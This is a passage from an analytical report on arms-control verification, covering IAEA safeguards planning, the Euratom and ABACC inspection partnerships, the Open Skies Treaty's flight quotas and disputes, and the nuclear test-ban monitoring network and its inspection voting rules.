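- how well the state and the agency cooperate
- the agency's past experience in the state

The list of factors was final, and the agency promised to leave out political considerations. It also said it had used factors of this kind since the 1970s. The first four are fairly easy to establish from documents and technical assessments. Cooperation is harder to judge, although the IAEA tied it to facts such as late reports, refused visas and delays in admitting inspectors. The agency still has to decide how many extra inspections a late report warrants. It required several levels of internal review to keep such decisions consistent, but the plans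 are internal documents. A state can discuss the relevant parts of its own plan but can't compare them with its rival's, whereas the OPCW's published formula would let it calculate both.

The IAEA replied to criticism about intelligence by saying that it would keep using the same types of information as before. The great majority came from states' own reports and the agency's inspections, including some 700,000 entries a year in reports on nuclear material. The agency would check any information from third parties and, where appropriate, ask the state concerned to explain. This was a weak answer to the critics, because the IAEA appears to rely on intelligence tips to find secret plants, and a single tip can redirect more effort than thousands of routine entries. But secret plants would be harder to find without the tips, and the IAEA had told its board as early as 1991 that it used information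 members had collected by national means.

The reply on legal powers was that the individual plans would create no new rights or duties. The IAEA would only adjust how often and how thoroughly it used the methods that existing agreements allowed. If it needed more from a state without a protocol, it would have to ask the state for it or use the special inspections that those agreements already provided for.

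The agency also said it aimed to use effort better within each state, not to shift it from one group of states to another. The OPCW's 2011 reform had likewise avoided moving inspections between countries. Such assurances make reform easier to accept but make it harder to move inspectors to the states where an extra visit would do the most good.

The changes were gradual. The IAEA said that the Safeguards Criteria would remain the main basis for inspecting declared plants in most states outside the 53 that already had individual plans. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, reports that the agency finished updating those 53 plans in 2016.

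### Uniform targets for routes

The plans needed to be more uniform, so in 2019 the IAEA began a project to make its methods more consistent. It finished the new internal procedure in 2024, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the procedure works.

Staff now estimate how long each route would take and put it in one of three classes: up to two years, two to five years, or longer. They used to make each estimate from scratch, but now use standard times for a model secret plant to process a bomb's worth of material. The agency defined this plant with help from experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, the United States and Brazil. The detection goal is higher for quicker routes and more sensitive material. Staff then set a performance target for each step so that the targets together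 meet the goal for the whole route, and choose inspections and other checks to reach the targets.

For secret steps, these checks include visits under the additional protocol and work at headquarters, such as studying satellite images and trade data. One visit to a plant can serve several objectives. The IAEA has brought back a uniform standard, but applies it to routes instead of plants. Two states can receive very different numbers of inspections and still face the same detection goal for the same kind of route.

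By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states, all of them with a protocol and the broader conclusion. The expected number of yearly field visits changed little. It stayed the same or fell in almost all of these states and rose slightly in a few. The IAEA considers the results consistent and reproducible, but outsiders can't test this without seeing the plans. The results also don't show how the method would divide effort among harder cases, because the agency had the fewest open questions about these 45 states. The agency is still adapting the method for states without the broader conclusion or without a protocol. In mid-2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force.

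In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on a similar number of activities in 2023, or nearly five days each. Calendar days are not quite the same as inspector days, but if the IAEA used the full 600 days at every plant with that ceiling under paragraph 80, about 23 such plants would take up the 2023 total.

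The agency's costs are modest for a worldwide inspectorate. An older IAEA summary lists 918 staff and contractors, 138.6 million from the regular budget, presumably in euros, and another 18.9 million in extra contributions. The two sums come to about 50,000 euros for each of 3,000 field activities, although the money also pays for laboratories, cameras and analysis at headquarters. Current costs are probably higher.

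The IAEA's workload has tended to grow faster than its funding. In the five years before the 2014 report, the material under safeguards grew by 14%, and the agency took on 136 more plants and other locations without a matching increase in resources. It has used technology to handle part of the extra work. By the end of 2013, it could monitor 123 plants remotely, and at 46 plants it used random inspections at short notice, so operators had to be ready for far more visits than they received. More recently, it has approved software that reviews surveillance images at seven plants in Canada, which saves inspectors substantial time.

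### One job, one person

The IAEA can also save effort by sharing work with regional inspectorates. The largest is Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, whose inspectors check civil nuclear plants in the member states. When the IAEA began inspecting in the same countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, much of the two inspectorates' work overlapped. IAEA staff observed Euratom's inspectors at some plants and formed joint teams with them at others.

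In 1991 both organisations reviewed these arrangements. According to *How EURATOM evaluates five years New Partnership Approach IAEA*, they found a high level of duplication and far more inspection than the IAEA carried out elsewhere. On 28 April 1992 they signed the New Partnership Approach, which replaced observation and joint teams. They would now plan inspections together, agree on an approach for each type of plant, and use the same instruments and methods. Under the principle of "one job, one person", they would send one inspector between them when a task needed only one.

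The IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions. According to an article in its bulletin, the agency did not delegate inspections or other essential tasks, and would carry out everything its criteria required. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "one job, one person", because if a Euratom inspector counts the fuel rods, the IAEA has to either rely on a count it didn't make or spend time on another one.

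Random repeat checks offer a compromise. Suppose Euratom checks 100 items and the IAEA repeats ten of those checks at random. If 20 of Euratom's results were wrong, the IAEA would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only two were wrong, its chance would be 19%. Repeat checks would therefore probably reveal widespread carelessness or deceit but could easily miss one or two false results, which could be enough to hide a serious loss where each item contains a lot of plutonium. This is a good reason for the IAEA to make the most sensitive measurements itself.

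In the same example, if each organisation had previously sent an inspector to all 100 checks, they would have done 200 jobs in total. With one inspector per check and ten repeats, they would do 110, a saving of 45%. However, IAEA inspectors had sometimes only observed, and some tasks still needed both organisations, so 45% is not an estimate of what the partnership saved. NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) finds no evidence that anyone systematically documented the efficiency gains it discusses from changes in the IAEA's working methods.

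The partnership may also have reduced the kind of loafing seen in the control-room experiments. An inspector who alone signs for a measurement has less reason to rely on a colleague, and a repeat check gives inspectors feedback on their own work.

### Two neighbours and a joint inspectorate

Argentina and Brazil created a joint inspectorate before they accepted IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. A bilateral agreement that took effect on 12 December 1991 established the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) and a common accounting system for nuclear material (ABACC, 2004). A day later, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement.

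ABACC combines party-on-party inspection with a permanent joint body by sending Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Both countries also kept their national nuclear authorities, so a plant may have to deal with three inspectorates (Marzo, 2021). *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes inspections that ABACC and the IAEA carry out jointly with staff from both countries.

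| Task | European Union | Argentina and Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Regional accounting for material | Euratom | ABACC, with the two national authorities |
| Planning inspections | Euratom and the IAEA together | ABACC and the IAEA in coordination |
| Carrying out checks | one inspector per job where possible | joint inspections by ABACC and the IAEA |
| Drawing conclusions | each organisation separately | each organisation separately |

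The four-party agreement requires the IAEA to verify the results of the common accounting system. According to NTI, this includes making its own measurements and observations, but the IAEA must take into account the regional system's effectiveness and avoid unnecessary duplication. ABACC gives Argentina and Brazil direct access to each other's plants. Other countries might still worry that the two could agree to overlook each other's violations. If they did, ABACC would be a captured monitor in the models' terms, and only the IAEA's independent measurements would offer a chance of detection.

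It is unclear how much effort ABACC saves the IAEA. It can reduce duplicated work during an inspection, but it has not qualified Argentina and Brazil for the larger reductions in effort that come with the broader conclusion. That conclusion requires an additional protocol, and neither country had one in force by mid-2025. Nuclear exporters have been more flexible. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate export controls, agreed to temporarily accept a regional arrangement like ABACC in place of a protocol when a country wanted to buy sensitive technology. But a protocol gives the IAEA's own inspectors wider access, and even an effective regional inspectorate can't replace that.

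## Open Skies: monitoring by quota

The OPCW and the IAEA have permanent inspectors, but under most agreements the parties inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted both arrangements among 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties use inspectors from the parties in 95% of cases and institutional inspectors, who come from a new or existing organisation, in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases.

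If these percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, they can only represent 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The tenfold difference would then depend on three bilateral cases, so the exact ratio means little, although the gap is too wide to be an accident of counting. The mechanisms are also not independent decisions, because each treaty has three on average, all written by the same negotiators.

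The counts show which arrangements governments were willing to sign, but not which catch more violations, because governments choose their inspectors to suit the weapon, the number of parties and the level of trust. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, and use this to argue that any multilateral AI treaty should have a new inspectorate. Their explanation is plausible, but about half of the multilateral mechanisms operate without institutional inspectors.

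The Treaty on Open Skies is a multilateral agreement that has no inspectorate and divides observation flights among its parties by quota. At its largest it had 34 parties, which allowed 1,122 possible pairings of observer and host.

### Flights in both directions

President Eisenhower proposed mutual reconnaissance flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected the idea as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. NATO countries and former Warsaw Pact members signed the treaty in March 1992, and it took effect in January 2002.

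Under the *Treaty on Open Skies*, the parties fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory, and no area is off limits. The cameras may show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, which is enough to recognise a tank but not its antenna. The observing state announces its arrival at least 72 hours ahead. It submits its route after it arrives and normally waits another 24 hours before flying, which gives the host a day to cover sensitive equipment. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, therefore considers the flights suitable for monitoring bases, airfields and missile sites over long periods, but not for surprise reconnaissance.

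Each party has a passive quota, which is the maximum number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, which is the maximum it may make. According to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's meetings, the quotas reflect a country's area, population and military, strategic and economic importance. The United States has a passive quota of 42. Russia and Belarus, which joined as a single group, share a passive quota of 42. Seven medium-sized countries have quotas of 12, and Portugal has the smallest, with 2. The original passive quotas add up to 225 flights a year, but the parties made only about 100 in 2017.

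As in the OPCW's formula, quotas rise much more slowly than size. Russia alone has about 48 times Germany's area, but its joint quota with Belarus is only three and a half times Germany's. Longer flights make up part of the difference. The treaty originally allowed flights of 5,000 to 6,500 kilometres over Russia and Belarus, depending on the airfield, and 1,200 kilometres over Germany. If every flight covered the full distance, observers could fly at least 210,000 kilometres a year over Russia and Belarus and 14,400 over Germany, a ratio of about 15 to 1.

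Two rules prevent a state from watching others much more than they watch it, or from concentrating on one rival. A state's total active quota can't exceed its total passive quota. Its flights over any other state can't exceed half of its own active quota or half of the other state's passive quota, whichever is less, rounded up. The table applies this second limit to Russia and Belarus, assuming they have their full active quota of 42. The last column gives their flights in the first distribution, which the negotiators wrote into the treaty.

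| Host | Passive quota | Most flights by Russia and Belarus | First distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 21 | 4 |
| Germany, France, United Kingdom | 12 each | 6 each | 3 each |
| Canada, Italy, Turkey | 12 each | 6 each | 2 each |
| Norway | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Denmark | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Greece | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Portugal | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The limit protects small hosts from repeated flights by a single state, but it can waste effort when a state has only one serious concern. Germany, with 12 flights, can fly at most six over Russia and Belarus and has to fly the rest elsewhere or leave them unused.

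The treaty also gives any two parties the right to make equal numbers of flights over each other. In the first distribution, however, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, while they received four over the United States. The actual numbers depend on what each state requests and what the others accept.

Each autumn the parties negotiate who may fly over whom in the following year. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, which includes every party, then has to approve the result by consensus, so a single objection can block it. A host doesn't have to accept more than one flight at a time. Conflicts over dates are easier to settle than quotas, because observers who can't agree draw lots.

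### Shared aircraft and shared images

Few parties have suitable aircraft. Graef (2020), in *Saving the Open Skies Treaty*, counts nine that had certified aircraft with sensors, one of which, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. The others can lease an aircraft from another party or join its flight. European states and Canada made 57 flights aboard American aircraft between 2002 and 2019, while the United States took part in 89 shared flights over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine using European aircraft. Sharing reduces costs and can let a small state observe more remote areas. Most flights over Siberia from the airfield at Ulan-Ude used the American aircraft, which could fly more than 6,000 kilometres, while the Swedish and Romanian aircraft could fly less than 3,000.

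A host may also require visitors to use the host's aircraft. To limit the opportunity to cheat, it must then provide cameras of the full permitted quality and let the visitors test them before the flight and operate them in the air.

The observer and the host both receive the images, and every other party can order copies from the observer. One flight can therefore serve all the parties, which avoids much of the duplication that occurs when monitors plan separately. Sharing images also makes free riding easy. Spitzer reports that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which count as one party for flights, accepted visits but flew no missions of their own, because they valued the treaty mainly for building confidence. Countries without reconnaissance satellites, such as Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, were more interested in the images.

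The two sides process the images together, so neither can easily forge them. Other governments should therefore find them more convincing than a rival's secret satellite photographs. But no common body interprets the images, and each government decides whether to raise an alarm. In 2014, when fighting began in eastern Ukraine, Western states made about 20 flights over the Russian side of the border. *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a question-and-answer document from the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, claims that the images proved there was no build-up of Russian forces, contrary to what politicians in Kyiv and Western capitals were saying.

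### How alliances divided the flights

NATO members agreed, at American initiative, not to fly over each other. Hungary and Romania had to end their 1991 bilateral agreement on observation flights after they joined the alliance. Graef finds that almost a third of the more than 1,500 flights since 2002 went over Russia and Belarus, although their original quota was less than a fifth of the total.

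In 2017 the United States and Russia were each obliged to accept up to 42 flights, but Russia received far more than the United States did. The United States made 16 flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia made 42 flights over nearly all of NATO's members, including seven over the United States. Few other countries had a reason to fly over the United States, so most of the flights it was obliged to accept never took place.

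Russia complained that being an alliance also gave NATO better access to images. If one member photographs Russia, any other member can order copies. NATO members don't photograph each other, so Russia has no copies to order and has to make its own flights. According to the ministry, this leaves Russia with less information than NATO.

The complaint is only partly justified. NATO members can share the cost of watching Russia, while Russia has to pay for all its flights over NATO. But if the alliance counts as one side, the quotas are equal, since Russia and Belarus can make 42 flights a year over everyone else and must accept 42 in return. Russia also had the right under the treaty to order copies of images from other countries' flights. In 2017 these included eight Ukrainian flights over Western countries, seven of them NATO members, though Russia may have had little wish to ask Ukraine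 for images after 2014.

The treaty lets allies register as a group and redistribute their active quotas among themselves. States outside the group may then make up to 50% more flights than usual over one member if they make fewer over the others. NATO's internal agreement did not create such a group, so Russia did not get this flexibility in return.

NATO also coordinated inspections under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The two agreements came out of parallel negotiations, but Open Skies opens whole countries to view from the air, while the conventional forces treaty relied on detailed data exchanges and ground inspections of particular sites and areas. A state with more declared units and sites had to accept more inspections under that treaty.

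In 1990 NATO set up a Verification Coordinating Committee, where members could compare their inspection plans to avoid clashes. This is especially useful for ground inspections, because two allies that visited the same Russian base in the same month would use up two of the visits Russia had to accept and might learn little more than from one. Under Open Skies, an ally can order the first flight's images instead of repeating the flight.

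In both cases NATO's members kept their own inspectors and aircraft and coordinated only how they used them. The agreement not to fly over each other also ruled out many flights, while the committee mainly helped members use their inspections better. Coordination within the alliance could not keep Russia in the conventional forces treaty. Russia stopped applying it in 2007, left its consultative group in 2015 and withdrew completely in 2023.

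### Restricted flights

The main Western complaint about Open Skies was Russia's 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad, a small and heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. A flight from the Kubinka airfield near Moscow could cover 5,500 kilometres, and Russia says some observers used about 1,600 of them to cross Kaliningrad back and forth, which disrupted its only international airport. Russia imposed the limit in June 2014, after Poland made one such flight.

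Russia argues that a flight of that length can still reach any point in Kaliningrad and photograph 77% to 98% of its territory. But this figure assumes the cameras' widest strip, and objects at the edge of the strip appear in less detail because they are farther away. The other parties considered the limit a violation that reduced coverage of an important area. The inspection models support their concern about a low limit on monitoring at a site where cheating is tempting.

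Western governments had other complaints. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the State Department said that Russia had restricted flights over Moscow and parts of south-western Russia and had sometimes failed to give observation flights priority over other air traffic. In September 2019 Russia stopped part of an American-Canadian flight over a large military exercise. Russia cited flight safety and says it offered new dates, which the observers declined.

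Russia, for its part, objected to a 900-kilometre limit on its flights over Hawaii, which it calculated should be at least 1,160 kilometres, and to the loss of overnight stops for its crews at American airfields. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the United States had announced some of these restrictions in 2017 in response to Russian ones, and that Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American aircraft. Parties that inspect each other can easily retaliate by restricting access, but each round of restrictions leaves both sides with less monitoring.

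The treaty had no independent body to judge these complaints. The Consultative Commission could discuss them, but the accused party could block any decision. Davis notes that the United States expressed serious concerns in its compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 but did not formally find Russia in violation. It first did so in 2018, in the first report drafted entirely under President Trump. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad four years earlier, so the timing of the finding probably reflected politics in Washington more than new evidence.

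### How one dispute stopped every flight

The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border with a country that is not a party. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. In 2010 it began refusing flights within 10 kilometres of its borders with them, because neither had joined the treaty. The other parties still regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which was a party. Russia points out that the closed strip made up only 0.02% of its territory, but accepting the restriction would have meant treating the two regions as independent states.

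Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing all Russian flights. In October 2017, as in several earlier years, Russia asked for a flight over Georgia in the following year's distribution of quotas. Georgia refused to approve any of the distribution. Without consensus there were no quotas, so the parties made no regular observation flights in 2018. Some held training flights to keep their crews in practice.

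A disagreement about one of the four flights Georgia had to accept each year stopped about 100 flights elsewhere. Under a partial safeguard in the treaty, a state's distribution from the previous year remains in force if the parties can't agree on a new one within three weeks. The safeguard did not keep the flights going in 2018, perhaps because Georgia withheld its consent from the whole package, not only from flights over its own territory. A rule that let every undisputed flight go ahead would have limited the damage.

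In an earlier deadlock, from January 2011 to July 2012, the Commission could take no decisions because Greece and Turkey disagreed about how its agenda should mention Cyprus's application to join.

In the spring of 2018 Russia offered to open the border strip permanently if Georgia accepted Russian flights, but Georgia did not change its position. In October the parties agreed on quotas for 2019. Russia says the agreement was possible because it did not ask for a flight over Georgia, although it had a right to one. The dispute remained unresolved, and in April 2019 Russia again refused a flight near the border, this time by Sweden, Germany and the United States.

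Requiring unanimity made it easier for rivals to join, because no majority could impose flights on them. But it also let a small country with a territorial dispute stop the monitoring of everyone else. The OPCW, by contrast, can draw its sites each year without every member's approval.

### Two withdrawals and the flights that remain

In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty because of Russia's violations, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. The remaining parties easily adjusted the quotas, agreeing on a distribution for 2021 in which Russia moved its flights over the United States, about six a year, to Europe.

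The images were a bigger problem, because Russia feared that NATO members would pass pictures of its territory to the United States, which no longer had to accept Russian flights. In December it demanded a legally binding promise that they would not, and gave the other parties until 1 January 2021 to accept its terms. Sixteen European states refused the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Graef doubts that Russia was mainly worried about military secrets, since American satellites could take pictures at least as good. He also points out that nobody could have verified such a promise. Officials from both sides watch film being processed, but digital files are easier to copy secretly.

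Russia withdrew on 18 December 2021, leaving Belarus, which had no aircraft of its own, without its partner. In *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Graef reports that several states had still applied for flights over Russia in 2022, but Russia declined. He also reports that by the end of 2021 the parties had not agreed on any quotas for 2022. He warned that flights might lose their purpose, since more than half of Canada's, for example, had gone over Russia and Belarus.

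The treaty is still in force among 32 parties, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so the only parties outside the alliance are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Unarmed observation aircraft can't enter a war zone, which rules out much of Ukraine. If NATO's members still refrain from flying over each other, they have very few places left to observe.

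The three flights that Bosnia's defence ministry announced for 2026 fit this pattern. Together, they would have brought observers from 14 NATO members to a country smaller than Ireland. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom* reported that Germany was to lead a flight in May with Croatia, France, Czechia and Hungary on board. RTV SLON's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* reported a June flight on a Turkish aircraft with British and Slovak participants. RTV SLON's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* announced a Romanian flight in September with Spain, Portugal and the three Benelux countries.

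## The test-ban network and the right to demand an inspection

Under Open Skies, one state's objection could stop all regular flights for a year, because every party had to approve the plan. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on fixed stations that record continuously, so no vote is needed before they observe a country. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It opened for signature in 1996 and had 179 parties by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But it can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have only signed, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed at all.

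The network already operates, but inspections have to wait until the treaty takes effect. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities by February 2026. Some measure vibrations in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and the rest test the air for radioactive traces.

### From signal to judgement

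Different parts of the network handle scanning, tracking and alarm. Fifty primary seismic stations do the scanning and continuously send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The centre's computers search for signals, work out which ones belong to the same event, and estimate its time, place and size. The centre can request recordings from 120 auxiliary stations to examine an event more closely. Analysts then correct the computers' results.

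Host states own and operate the stations. Under the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), the organisation pays to run the primary stations. For auxiliary stations, it pays mainly for upgrades and for sending and authenticating the data. A state that already measures earthquakes can therefore contribute at little cost to the other parties.

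A government could also switch off the stations it hosts, because it owns them. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and has kept sending data since it revoked its ratification, as the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

The centre also screens events, using measurements that tend to differ between earthquakes and explosions, but it does not decide what an event was. Each state makes that judgement, with access to all the raw data, and can run its own national data centre to do so. Varnum's *The United States National Data Center* describes a full-scale one run by the US Air Force. A smaller state can get the Vienna centre's standard reports at the organisation's expense, but if it simply trusts them, it does not add an independent check.

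### One North Korean test, step by step

On 3 September 2017, North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test. The table follows the account in the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

| Time after the explosion | What the network produced |
|---|---|
| At once | automatic detection from 36 seismic stations; data available to member states |
| About one hour | first automatic analysis |
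| Four and six hours | more refined automatic results |
| Two days | analysts' bulletin, using 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two ocean stations and one that records low sound in the air |
| Weeks and months | search for radioactivity, without success |

At that time the CTBTO had certified 42 primary and 107 auxiliary stations, so most of the seismic network had recorded the event. The analysts raised the estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1 and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres, small enough for an inspection under the treaty. They concluded that the signals were consistent with a man-made explosion. A second, much weaker event followed after eight and a half minutes, and the CTBTO later found it consistent with the collapse of the underground cavity.

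Only radioactivity can prove that an explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's 2013 test, stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon, but only after about 55 days. The network found none after the 2017 test. According to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017), South Korean monitors did detect some, but other sources of the gas had to be ruled out.

On the day of North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, the CTBTO (2017) described it only as an "unusual seismic event". National institutions could go further. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological observatory, called it a nuclear test in *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) and estimated its force at 120,000 tonnes of TNT. North Korea had announced the test itself, which left little room for dispute. If a state denied a similar explosion, other governments would have the same data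 but no verdict from the CTBTO to rely on.

### What three trials taught

The network grew out of work by the Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 and made all its decisions unanimously. Over 50 countries took part. The group tested its ideas in three international trials, and each one changed what national and international centres had to do.

The 1984 trial ran from 15 October to 15 December (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts*). National staff read the arrival times and other features of seismic waves from their own recordings. They sent these readings over a telex-based weather network to experimental international centres, which combined them. The centres did not receive the recordings, so they could not check a doubtful reading or look for signals that national staff had missed.

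In the second trial, from 22 April to 9 June 1991, 34 countries operated 60 stations. Their national centres still took the readings but now also sent excerpts from the recordings. Four international centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, each made a list of events and compared it with the other centres' lists every day. According to the experts' preliminary report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the excerpts made the lists considerably better, especially the estimates of depth, which are important because an event deep in the Earth cannot be a bomb test. The international centres also picked out several hundred signals that were missing from the national readings.

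The trial also had serious problems. About 20% of the readings arrived late, and the centres could not match more than half of them to any event. The final bulletins were usually a day or two behind the seven-day schedule, and a few were at least 15 days late. Half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network detected many small quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America poorly.

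The four centres also disagreed. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared on all four lists, and about another 40% were missing from at least two. North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* describes reconciling the lists as a very complex task and presents the advantage of using one centre as the trial's main lesson.

In principle, four centres would protect against one that secretly worked for a violator. But if honest centres disagree this often, a missing event is weak evidence that a centre is dishonest. The present network has one centre, in Vienna, but gives every state the raw data, so a government that distrusts the centre can repeat the analysis.

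The third trial began on a small scale in 1993 and ran in full from January 1995. By then, political changes had ended long-standing objections to sending recordings continuously. More than 50 stations sent them to a single prototype centre near Washington, which also detected the signals, a job previously done by the national centres. At first the centre published each day's bulletin within 48 hours of the end of that day. From June 1996 its analysts worked five days a week instead of seven, and a bulletin could take up to 120 hours. Over five years the centre listed 99,212 events, about 53 a day. Analysts still had to check the programs' results. They rejected about half of the events the programs had found and added events the programs had missed, which made up about a tenth of those in the final bulletins.

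Bulletins came from a single centre, so when its database failed in May 1995, none appeared for seven days. That was the only gap before the Vienna centre took over on 20 February 2000.

Two experiments at the prototype centre in 1996 support the present division of work. In one, the analysts used much more auxiliary data than usual, but their results improved only slightly. This is a good reason to request auxiliary data only when an event deserves a closer look. In the other, two teams analysed the same data independently, and their results differed mainly on events near the limit of what the system could detect. Experts are therefore most likely to disagree about small events, and a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to keep its tests small.

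### Three inspections or seven

The present network can identify explosions as small as 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had aimed for a limit of 1,000 tonnes. Floyd expects the limit to fall further but told Chernenko that the network will never detect explosions with a force close to zero. The treaty bans those too, so verifying compliance also requires inspections.

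In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, an American magazine on security policy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year in early 1963, while Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities for spying.

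The difference between three and seven inspections could have affected deterrence. Suppose that each year seismologists detected 20 events in the Soviet Union that they could not identify, and that one was a secret test. Three inspections would give a 15% chance of visiting the test site, and seven would give 35%. Under the deterrence condition described earlier, and assuming that inspectors always recognised a test site, three inspections would deter cheating only if the harm from exposure was at least 5.7 times the benefit of a secret test. With seven inspections, 1.9 times the benefit would be enough.

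Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unexplained, but they could not measure what a secret test was worth to Moscow or how much spying Moscow should tolerate. They could, however, make the number of inspections matter less by using better instruments to leave fewer events unexplained. If one of 20 unexplained events were a secret test, seven inspections would have a 35% chance of reaching it. If better instruments reduced the 20 events to five, three inspections would have a 60% chance.

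The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so the number of inspections was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

### Votes to start and votes to stop

Any party to the 1996 treaty may request an inspection, and the 51-member Executive Council decides each case. The treaty sets no yearly quota. The organisation informs the accused state within six hours and asks it for an explanation within 72 hours. The Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, and if it approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

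Approving an inspection requires 30 votes in the Council, halfway between a simple majority of 26 and the 34 needed for most other important decisions. The threshold therefore looks more like a compromise than a technical calculation. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with each other on important aspects of verification.

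The treaty divides the Executive Council's seats among six regions. Approving an inspection takes 30 votes, and the three largest regions have 29 seats between them, so the votes must come from at least four regions. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected may join the debate but not vote.

The treaty makes it easier to continue an inspection than to start one. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and their work continues unless 26 members vote to end it. Drilling for samples needs 26 votes in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more.

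Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, which is separate from the routine visits drawn by lot. The burden falls on those who oppose the inspection, because the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority. The IAEA itself can seek a special inspection if routine inspections and the state's own information are not enough.

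| | Test-ban inspection | Chemical challenge inspection | IAEA special inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | any party | any party | the IAEA |
| Decision | needs 30 of 51 Council votes | goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members object | needs the state's agreement, but the IAEA's board can demand urgent action |
| Effect of an abstention | helps to block it | helps it go ahead | depends on the board's vote |
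| Use so far | none; treaty not in force | none known | carried out in Romania in 1992; refused by North Korea in 1993 |

Suppose 40% of a council supports an inspection, 30% opposes it and 30% abstains. Under the test-ban rule, the request would get about 20 of the 30 votes it needs and fail. Under the chemical rule, the inspection would go ahead because only about 12 members would object, and blocking it takes 31. If members are ranked from most to least willing to inspect, the thirtieth of 51 decides the outcome under the test-ban rule, and the eleventh of 41 decides it under the chemical rule.

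The IAEA relies less on votes between rival states to start the process, but it still needs the inspected state to let it in. In 1992, Romania's new government invited the agency to examine activities under the previous government. When the IAEA asked North Korea for access to two sites in 1993, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the United Nations Security Council. The request made the dispute public but did not lead to an inspection of the sites.

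The CTBTO can only rehearse inspections, and it held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. A third began in Namibia in November 2026 with about 250 experts, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Organisers hid evidence of an imaginary test, and some participants played the accused state while others played its accusers. Such exercises can test instruments and procedures, but not whether 30 governments would vote against a powerful country.

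### Frivolous, blocked and unmade demands

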